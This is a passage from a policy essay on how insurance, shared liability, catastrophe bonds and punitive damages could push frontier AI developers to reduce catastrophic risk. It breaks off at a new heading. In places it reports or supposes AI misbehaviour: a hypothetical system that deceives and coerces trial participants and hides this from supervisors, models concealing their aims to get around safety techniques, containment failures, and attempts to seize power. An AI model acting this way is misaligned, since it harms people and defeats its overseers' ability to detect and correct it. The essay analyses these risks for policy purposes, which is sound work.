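No developer would buy the first measure on its own. If all five bought it, each would pay $2 billion and avoid $2.5 billion of expected losses, for a gain of $500 million a year. But any one of them would gain more by letting the other four pay, because it would avoid $2 billion of expected losses and spend nothing. An industry body that could force its members to take part would solve this problem. It would not make them buy the second measure, because the developers together would save only $1.25 billion a year, although society would gain $2.5 billion.

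The nuclear industry set up a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in less than six months. INPO inspects plants, trains staff and shares what it learns. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives of nuclear companies meet privately at a yearly conference and see a ranking of performance from best to worst. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a surprising success for self-regulation, and Trout agrees that INPO greatly improved safety. The industry later gave INPO more power by requiring companies to be members to get cover from the industry's own mutual insurer.

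The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead credits the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and to the public scrutiny that followed the accident. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) doubts that safety improved as much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had claimed. It reports that some problems the NRC itself called high priority had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years. INPO also relied on the NRC, which could revoke licenses. Trout describes how INPO once forced out two senior executives at a nuclear company by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure might have achieved much less without a regulator that could close plants.

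A shared reputation can also give an industry a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, embarrassing facts about both began to come out in court. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. The settlement protected the industry's name, but it also kept the public from learning information that might have made other plants safer.

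AI developers would find it harder to police each other than nuclear plant operators did. Most American electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so an operator that helped another plant did not lose customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves. Trout thinks their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is still very far from resembling INPO. The Forum would also need a way to restrain developers who sincerely believe their models are safe, because fear for the industry's reputation will not stop a company that sees no danger. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will make the mistake.

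The nuclear industry was also lucky that the accident it learned from, Three Mile Island, did little direct harm. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only afterwards, although its leaders could have worked out years earlier that its companies shared a reputation. AI developers can learn from this example, but their own first serious accident may do more harm.

### What visible care can earn

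Developers do get some credit for care that customers can see. Ortutay reports that Anthropic markets itself to businesses as the safety-minded choice, and that a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in much of its revenue. Customers that large can ask to see test results, and losing one would hurt. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $33 billion a year, so the $2 billion measure would cost about 6 percent of annual revenue. A company of Anthropic's size should buy it if skipping it would drive away customers who bring in somewhat more than 6 percent of revenue. The threshold is above 6 percent because a company that loses customers also saves the cost of serving them.

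Losing customers now changes a company's incentives far more than the distant threat of a catastrophe does. But business buyers mostly want to know whether a model will leak their data or ruin their accounts, because its usefulness to a terrorist does not affect their own work. Some will ask about that danger anyway, perhaps because their staff or customers expect them to, but they may not be able to judge the answer. Trout reports that many commentators consider the risks of AI systems extremely difficult for business customers to evaluate, because the systems are complex, change fast and rely on training data that outsiders cannot see.

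Published safety frameworks and outside evaluators can help customers judge how careful a developer is. A framework, which some state laws now require, states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can then check whether the developer does what it promised. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could demand narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. If such evaluators found that a developer had skipped a promised safeguard, customers would learn of it before a disaster.

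Such promises might carry some weight because, as Klein and Leffler argue, a company can reassure buyers by spending money on things that lose their value if it cheats, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Anthropic has spent years building a name for safety, and would lose some of that investment if it broke its word. A developer that never claimed to be especially careful has less to lose. Employees also judge whether a company keeps its promises, and they see much that customers do not. Coxon's public criticism is the kind of penalty Klein and Leffler's model predicts, but it was not very heavy, since investors paid more for the shares two months later than the company had first suggested.

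Near-misses can make a rare risk more familiar. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that when one company is sued over pollution, its competitors clean up as well, because they see that they could be next and their own customers and investors start to suspect them of similar problems. An AI incident could have the same effect if people hear about it.

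In the invented case, near-misses could be enough to change the decision. Suppose the developer worth $1.75 trillion also has a 10 percent chance each year of a smaller public incident, such as a serious cyberattack, that would cost it 2 percent of its value, or $35 billion. If the safety measure halved that chance too, it would save the owners another $1.75 billion a year. With the $875 million from reducing the risk of catastrophe, the total would be about $2.6 billion, so the developer would pay the $2 billion. But the developer might find a cheaper way to prevent the cyberattacks, or to keep them out of the news, and then it would have no more reason to prevent the catastrophe than before.

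Reputation can therefore deter large disasters when smaller incidents share their causes. Cyberattacks are the best example, because criminals attempt them constantly and the victims often notice. Biological weapons are a harder case, because although developers can catch people asking for help, customers learn about these attempts only if the developer discloses them, and a developer that looks less carefully has fewer to disclose. Extinction would leave no customers to react, so reputation can deter it only through smaller incidents that happen first.

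The hardest case is a model that causes harm inside the company that built it, before anyone has bought it. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It also warned that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned. If that happens, even an honest developer will have less evidence to show customers that it has been careful.

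## What compulsory insurance, shared liability and catastrophe bonds could cover

After a mass-casualty catastrophe, many survivors could still help pay for the damage, even if the developer responsible had gone bankrupt. Several writers have therefore looked for ways to use other people's money to compensate victims. A law could require developers to buy insurance they would not choose themselves, or require their rivals to pay what they cannot. Investors could also set money aside in advance. Any of these would provide more compensation. Whether they would also make a catastrophe less likely depends on who would lose money and whether those people can influence how the developer behaves.

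### How nuclear power companies share the cost of an accident

In the 1950s most American electric utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers did not offer it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, Gudgel (2023) credits the resulting partnership between government, insurers and power companies with making commercial nuclear power possible. The act limits the industry's liability to the public after an accident and determines who pays up to that limit.

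The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each nuclear plant site must carry as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If the harm from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country split the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, these charges could raise about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge would bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

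The companies pay the shared charges only after an accident. They do not have to keep $15 billion idle until then, so they avoid the cost of capital that made full cover for the AI catastrophe so expensive. But victims may have to wait for their money. The law limits the other operators' payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year to avoid ruining them, so the pool can pay only about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay in full.

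The private policy worked well in its biggest test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet been bad enough to trigger the shared charges, but one could easily exceed them. The Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American companies would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident, even with a separate round of charges for each reactor.

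Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it saves the industry money on insurance and protects it from the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it guarantees victims a source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or not as quickly. The act can get more money to victims while taking less from the company that harmed them. Suppose a company with one reactor and $5 billion of other assets causes $20 billion of harm. Without the act, its victims could collect about $5 billion. With the act, they could collect $16.3 billion, but the company would contribute only $166 million beyond its insurance, the same as a blameless company with one reactor. It would also lose its own reactor, which is a good reason to be careful.

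The shared charges are the same for careful and careless operators, so only the price of the private policy can reward care. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the policy, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect and rate the plants. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports and the nuclear industry's private safety index, so they seem to reflect real differences in safety.

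The surcharge is probably too small to matter much. The average premium for a site in 2025 was about $1.5 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even if a bad rating doubled it, the owner would pay another $1.5 million a year, which is very little for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity. Losing the policy would be far more serious, since the law requires every licensed plant to have one.

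Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' figure was closer to the record of actual accidents when the regulator reviewed it in 1992. Premiums also have to cover the cost of capital, so some of this apparent foresight may be a safety margin. After inflation, the most that insurers will cover has hardly grown since 1957, and it makes up only 3 percent of the $16.3 billion.

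### A compulsory policy for frontier developers

In a 2025 paper, Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The few developers at the frontier would each have to carry about $2 billion or more of liability insurance against a short list of catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the dangers they usually refuse to cover, such as biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure. He leaves out everyday errors, like a chatbot's bad advice, because customers and ordinary insurers already give companies good reason to prevent them.

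Trout contrasts this with a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million each in insurance for all kinds of AI harm, which he thinks would achieve very little. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude the worst risks if the law let them, and learn about the rest from claims. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few clients could not risk waiting for claims, so it would have to study the causes of a disaster in advance. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million already get far more attention than smaller ones.

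Under a weaker law, the largest companies would probably insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The Price-Anderson Act, as published by OpenJurist, allows something similar by letting a nuclear operator count self-insurance toward the first layer of protection, on terms set by the regulator. Trout would forbid AI developers from using captives because a captive belongs to the company it is supposed to keep in check. He would also require any insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, which should help it resist pressure from developers to charge too little.

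Trout expects the market to supply no more than about $500 million of this cover, so the law would need a new kind of insurer. He prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. It would return any surplus to them, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology. If they could not agree to form one, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool, though it would charge more. The nuclear industry has both a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves.

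Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of a policy's limit each year, so a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. A mutual should be cheaper, but it would start with very little money. If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, they would need four years without a claim to save enough for one $2 billion payout. Until then, the mutual would have to buy reinsurance or be able to demand more money from its members after a disaster, as the nuclear industry does.

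Compulsory insurance would create moral hazard mainly for smaller disasters. It would hardly affect a developer's reasons for avoiding the hypothetical catastrophe in which its model kills a million people, because that would ruin the company with or without $2 billion of cover. But suppose a developer has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of harm. Its expected loss is $40 million a year without insurance and nothing with a policy that covers the full amount. If the insurer could not tell how careful the developer was, the policy would make the developer more careless about preventing such accidents. For this reason, insurers usually leave the client to pay the first part of any loss.

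### Making rivals pay

Much more money would be available if developers had to pay for one another's disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should owe the rest. Friedman models this on the guaranty association in each US state, which collects money from other insurers to pay the customers of an insurer that fails. He has very large disasters in mind, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

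Nuclear operators all pay the same charge per reactor, but Friedman would charge riskier developers more. He suggests estimating a developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size more than its caution. A developer that bought the $2 billion safety measure would have as much computing power as before, so it would owe the same share. The formula could include safety practices too, but then someone would have to inspect them.

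In the simplest version, the developer at fault would pay until it had nothing left, and only then would its rivals owe anything. Its owners would still lose everything, whereas the owners of a nuclear plant can keep their other assets. Friedman worries that this rule could be too rigid, because the bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy what was left of it. He would consider letting rivals step in earlier, perhaps by lending the company money. That would weaken the incentive to take care if the owners expected to keep their company.

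His main hope is that developers would start to watch one another, since they understand the technology better than regulators do. If a catastrophe would ruin only the company that caused it, none of the five developers worth $1 trillion each would pay $2 billion for a measure that halved its own risk. Under shared liability, each would lose its $1 trillion if any of the five caused a catastrophe. They would all gain if all five bought the measure, just as they would if they feared that governments would ban the technology.

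Developers would therefore have good reason to agree on safety measures and check compliance. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law, to remove any doubt about their legality. The developers would still have to enforce the agreements, because each would prefer to let the others pay for safety. They might also struggle to check a rival's secret work, and a careless developer could ruin a careful one that had no power to stop it.

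The five companies could pay $5 trillion on paper, half of the harm, but they would probably all lose much of their value at the same time. Customers and investors would abandon the whole industry, and any developer that tried to sell data centers to pay its share would be competing with rivals trying to sell theirs. If the four rivals lost 80 percent of their value before paying anything, they would have $800 billion left for the victims, or 8 percent of the harm. Spreading the payments over many years, as the nuclear industry does, might keep more of the companies in business, but victims would have to wait for their money.

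The same problem weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If rivals expect to lose 80 percent of their value anyway, shared liability puts only the remaining 20 percent at stake. If they expect governments to ban the technology, they already stand to lose everything, and shared liability adds no further incentive. It makes the most difference when rivals would otherwise survive, or even profit by taking over the failed company's customers.

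Friedman accepts that moral hazard could be a problem if rivals paid too early, but points out that developers with limited assets can already leave part of the cost of a disaster to the public. His proposal would shift that cost to companies that can act to reduce the risk. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter article by Friedman, adds that commercial insurance could pay first, with rivals owing money only once it ran out. But neither insurers nor rivals would pay unless a court first held the original developer liable, and victims may struggle to prove which model contributed to an attack.

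### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Investors outside the AI industry could also provide money. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a disaster defined in the contract occurred, some or all of the proceeds would go toward the damage and investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims would not have to rely on an insurer or a rival developer that might itself be bankrupt.

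This security is expensive because investors want to be paid several times their expected loss. The proposal assumes that they would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and want another four to six times that for the uncertainty, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent of the sum at stake. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, they could support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The proposal suggests that this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

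The coupon could reward care if it were lower for developers whose safety practices an independent rater scored more highly. For a $500 million bond, cutting the expected yearly loss from 2 percent to 1 percent would save $25 million to $35 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of testing. But a 2 percent yearly loss implies a trigger that covers disasters much more common than the hypothetical catastrophe. If the bond covered only a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, halving that risk would save less than $2 million a year.

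A bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages should cover the right disasters, but the money might arrive years late. A trigger that is easier to measure, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, could release the money sooner, but it would miss an attack by a terrorist who used a well-behaved model to design a virus. A third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass some total. This avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness across the others. The proposal suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

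Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably send AI shares down just as bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but whoever took the other side of those bets would want to be paid for it.

According to the proposal, if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a useful warning that the danger was greater than regulators thought. The bonds might also fail to sell because investors did not understand them. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do and someone has to assess it before the bond can go on sale. They estimate that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover against cyberattacks. Bonds could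 add some money, but investors would need the same inspections as insurers.

### What happened with cyber insurance

All these proposals work better if someone can tell which developers are careful. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can, because cyber insurers mostly failed to tell which of their clients were careful. Many set premiums by revenue or industry, and some kept using crude questionnaires even when better tests were available, because clients disliked intrusive inspections and could switch insurers.

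Insurers also knew too little about the attacks. American companies did not have to report most of them, and often kept them quiet to protect their reputations. Early policies mainly covered stolen personal data, because state laws required companies to report those thefts. Then attackers changed their methods, and in 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of ransomware claims. They doubled or tripled the premiums of many clients.

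Insurers could not always learn which protections worked, even from their own claims. After an attack, an insurer often provides a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because the victims could use it in court. Avoiding a record may have reduced what the client owed, but it did nothing to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would do the same, perhaps while demanding safeguards that look good in court but make little difference to safety.

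Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they broadly agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also points out that the business is profitable. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks struck companies around the world, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of what they collected in premiums. Trout concedes that this shows only that they charged enough on average, not that they could tell careful clients from careless ones. The insurers also protected their profits by excluding many of the worst attacks from coverage.

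He argues that even crude prices would help, because a premium based on a developer's size would rise as the developer deployed more AI, discouraging it from expanding too fast. This is right in principle, but a $2 billion policy would have little effect. Even at $200 million a year, the premium would be about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $33 billion, and a company racing for a market worth trillions would hardly slow down to save part of that.

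His stronger reply is a theory of when insurance reduces harm. Insurance gives clients less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer does more than enough to offset this. That is most likely when clients were taking too little care to begin with. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that does not catch fire, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention.

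Studies of pollution fit this theory fairly well. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have improved companies' behavior only a little, and in some cases made it worse. Insurance against severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced the harm. Trout also expects more from an insurer that specializes in one industry and has a few large clients. If it has no competitors, it can pay for safety research without worrying that a rival will use the results to undercut it. Many of the successes he cites involved mutuals, whose members benefit directly from fewer claims.

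Frontier AI is like nuclear power in having only a few large companies to inspect, but more like cybersecurity in how fast the technology changes and attackers adapt. Even for nuclear power, it is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety was due to insurers, because the government and the industry's own safety body were inspecting the same plants.

In negligence cases, courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so a mutual that covered every frontier developer could reduce its claims by keeping that standard low. It might also be reluctant to fund research that would raise the standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for the catastrophes the policy would cover, since lawyers would then have less to gain by hiding evidence.

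Public money can produce worse moral hazard than private insurance if nobody checks how careful companies are. Trout's example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout and colleagues also report evidence of moral hazard from the federal program that shares terrorism losses with insurers. They would want the government to require safety measures in return for any similar promise to AI developers.

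Schwarcz and Wolff would begin by requiring developers to report incidents and safeguards. Trout agrees that this would help, and he is more hopeful about what insurers could do with the information. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it. He does not expect the market to solve the problem by itself, since his plan depends on the government requiring insurance that developers would not otherwise buy.

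### How much of $10 trillion they would reach

The table applies each arrangement to the hypothetical catastrophe. It assumes that an AI version of the nuclear layers would be the same size as the original, and that five developers were each worth $1 trillion before the disaster.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | Does care lower the price? | Where it stops | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
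| Compulsory policy | Developers pay premiums beforehand, and the insurer or mutual pays claims afterward | Yes, if the insurer can judge care | $2 billion | 0.02 percent |
| Nuclear-style layers | An insurer, then the whole industry, after the disaster | Only for the private policy | $16.3 billion | 0.16 percent |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who put the money in beforehand | Yes, if the safety rating is accurate | $500 million at first, perhaps $5 billion later | 0.005 to 0.05 percent |
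| Shared liability | The four rivals, after the disaster | Only if the formula measures care | $4 trillion, or $800 billion if their value falls by 80 percent | 40 or 8 percent |

Apart from shared liability, these measures would cover only a tiny fraction of the harm. A $2 billion policy, $5 billion of bonds and a pool the size of the nuclear industry's would together provide $23.3 billion. At $10 million a life, that would compensate for about 2,300 of the million deaths.

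The effect on incentives would be just as small. Halving the 1 in 1,000 risk would reduce the combined expected payments of everyone who had promised that $23.3 billion by about $12 million a year, so they could not afford to offer a developer a discount anywhere near the $2 billion cost of the measure.

They might still pay for cheaper precautions. Suppose each of the five developers also has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a less severe disaster, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, that would use up its $2 billion of cover. A mutual that insured all five would expect to pay $200 million a year in claims. If a research program costing $15 million a year could make these disasters a tenth less likely, the mutual would expect to save $20 million a year and should fund the program. A single developer without insurance would expect to save only $4 million a year from the same research, so it would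 not fund the program alone.

The benefit to the public could be far larger. If the research also made the $10 trillion catastrophe a tenth less likely at all five companies, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. The mutual could bring this about without aiming to, but only if the two disasters had causes in common. Better security around a model might prevent both a cyberattack and the theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon, but better hospital backups would help only with the cyberattack.

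Trout suspects that insurers and developers would do little more to prevent a disaster once liability passed a certain level. If he is right, a policy with a fairly low limit could pay for most of the useful inspections, but it would not pay for the $2 billion measure, which makes financial sense only to someone with at least $4 trillion at stake.

Compulsory insurance gives an insurer much more power over a developer, because the insurer can shut the developer down by refusing cover. A company worth $1.75 trillion would rather spend $2 billion a year on a safety measure than close. But the measure would reduce the insurer's expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $1 million a year, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it unless the law required it to.

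## Charging for extinction risk before it happens

Compulsory insurance would do even less about extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay for it. Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout have each proposed a way to charge developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. Weil would have courts add the charge to the damages for smaller accidents, and Trout would have the government collect a fee for each large training run.

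### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. American courts normally reserve them for malice or recklessness. Weil wants courts to award them after what he calls a "warning shot", an accident that the company can pay for but that shows it was also risking one too large to pay for.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. But a system willing to do this might have waited and done something much worse. If the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add the expected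 harm of $2 billion to the award, or $20 million for each injured participant.

That award is too small if the accident itself was unlikely. If the company had only a 1 percent chance of causing such an accident, it would have expected to pay just $20 million for imposing a $2 billion risk on everyone else. To charge for the whole risk, the court has to divide by the chance of the accident. Let *N* be the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, and *a* the chance of the smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The award should be:

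*N/a*

The company faces this award with probability *a*, so on average it pays *a × N/a*, which is *N*. For the clinical trial, the award would be $200 billion.

A fuller formula appears in Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*S* is one plaintiff's punitive damages, *CP* is that plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. The last term adjusts for the kind of accident and is 1 if only one kind is possible. If that accident would do total harm *C*, then *CT* is *aC*, and the plaintiffs' awards add up to *N/a*. But Weil also suggests that a court could find *CT* by adding up the harm the system has actually done. *CT* would then be *C*, and the company would again pay too little.

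### How many warnings it takes

The hypothetical catastrophe has an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If the developer has a 1 percent chance each year of a warning accident, the award has to be $1 trillion for expected damages to equal that harm. At 0.1 percent, it has to be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. In the table's hypothetical case, the $2 billion safety measure halves the chance of catastrophe but does not change the chance of a warning accident.

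| Yearly chance of a warning accident | Warnings per catastrophe | Award needed | Expected yearly payment by a $1.75 trillion developer | Yearly saving on awards from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 percent | 10 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1 percent | 1 | $10 trillion | $1.75 billion | Nothing |

As long as the developer can pay, the scheme gives it a reason to invest in safety where ordinary damages could not. The developer buys the measure that halves the risk, because that also halves the award. It even has a reason to buy the containment system, which would cut the deaths from a million to 200,000 and save it $8 billion a year.

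Weil accepts that when warnings are rare, a company's assets again limit the damages it can pay. With 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only 10 they would probably not deter the most extreme risks. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he puts the largest insurance policies at about $10 billion. It would therefore take 1,000 warnings to charge a developer relying on insurance alone for the whole risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

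Deterring extinction risk would require far larger awards. In the same interview, Weil imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and an even chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 billion and the expected gain is $50 billion, so the company should stop, but it would profit from going ahead. If it had a 10 percent chance of causing a warning accident first, an $800 billion award for that accident would deter it, but only if it could pay. With warnings that common, a developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay the full charge only for extinction risks below about 1 in 460,000. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $800 trillion.

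Some catastrophes may come without warning. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would be short-sighted enough to be caught, like the one running the drug trial, and others would try to seize power and fail. He added that liability can influence companies before any such accident happens, as long as they expect that one might. Courts cannot announce their rulings in advance, but a legislature could pass a law before the first case.

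Warnings of some kind seem fairly common. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). But a containment failure leads to an award of damages only if it injures someone who can sue, and some of the worst risks may have nothing in common with such failures.

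### Preventing the warning and leaving the disaster

A developer might also make warning accidents rarer without making the catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a cheap filter cut the yearly chance of a warning from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The court would divide by the smaller chance and raise the award from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which would keep the developer's expected bill at $10 billion a year if it could pay in full. But the developer has only $1.75 trillion to lose, so its expected bill would fall to $1.75 billion a year. It would save $8.25 billion by removing most of the public's warnings, compared with $5 billion from the real safety measure.

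Weil says he is worried about this, and he addresses it with the last term of the formula, which compares how closely different accidents are tied to the catastrophe, measured as an elasticity. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent.

Suppose a developer's models cause two kinds of accident, each with a 1 percent yearly chance and each doing $10 million of harm. In one, a model deceives its supervisors, and in the other, it misreads a drug label. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for misreading. Without the last term, the award for either accident would be $500 billion. With it, the award is about $833 billion for deception and $167 billion for misreading. The developer still expects to pay a total of $10 billion a year, but it now has five times as much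 financial incentive to prevent deception as to prevent misreading.

This is a sensible adjustment, but it would be hard to apply. The elasticity depends on which precaution the jury has in mind. Both a thorough cure for deception and the cheap filter would prevent the accident, but the cure might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, while the filter would not reduce it at all. The formula also redistributes the charge among accidents without reducing the total, so a developer's accidents would carry the whole $10 billion even if none of them had much to do with the catastrophe. Weil proposes a stricter rule in a comment on his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of further reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Unrelated accidents would then carry no extra charge,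 and if a developer had only unrelated accidents, its catastrophic risk would go unpriced.

Insurance could make the problem worse. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that insurers might cover liability for near misses. But an insurer with a $20 billion policy limit would pay the same amount whether the award was $500 billion or $1 trillion. It would gain from making near misses rarer, but not from making the catastrophe less likely.

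### What juries and the Constitution would allow

The jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that experts test the system for particular routes to catastrophe, such as helping someone build a weapon. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system was able to take it, the chance that it would, and the harm if it did. Multiplying these three estimates for each route and adding the results gives a lower bound for *N*, since it leaves out any route the experts missed. Jurors would also have to avoid hindsight, because the question is what a reasonable person would have estimated before training or releasing the system.

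Each side would bring its own experts, and their estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil thinks the system can tolerate this because a company planning ahead cares about the average award, so juries can be badly wrong in individual cases if their errors cancel out. That works when the company can pay every award in full. But suppose half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $2 trillion. The average award is the correct $1 trillion, but a developer worth $1.75 trillion can't lose more than that, so its average loss is only $875 billion. Large errors therefore favor the company, even when they are unbiased.

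The economist Robin Hanson proposed leaving juries less room for error by setting the award with a fixed formula, based on how many listed dangerous features the accident involved. Weil finds that formula arbitrary and points out that many of the features are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula in a statute, but does not think anyone can write one yet.

Evidence of the risk may also be hard to obtain. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their products, because a record of known risks can expose them to punitive damages. Weil's scheme would greatly increase that exposure. A developer whose own tests put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would give plaintiffs the most important number in the case. Weil would also hold companies responsible for what they should have known, which helps, but a jury may struggle to determine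 what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

American law would have to change a good deal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy constitutional due process. If a warning accident did $10 million of harm, an award of nine times that would be $90 million, while the invented case calls for $1 trillion, or 100,000 times the harm. Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples, and thinks a statute might ease the Court's concern that companies get fair notice of penalties. But a statute can't override the Constitution, and it is hard to imagine the Court accepting a multiple of 100,000.

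Courts would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and base an award on harm that never occurred, for which Weil knows of no precedent. He does not expect courts to make these changes on their own. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where wrongdoers escape liability, but courts have not adopted even that rule.

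A smaller problem is how existing law values a death. In almost every state, damages for a death exclude what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule that way, but he would like legislatures to fix it.

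### A government fee set by experts

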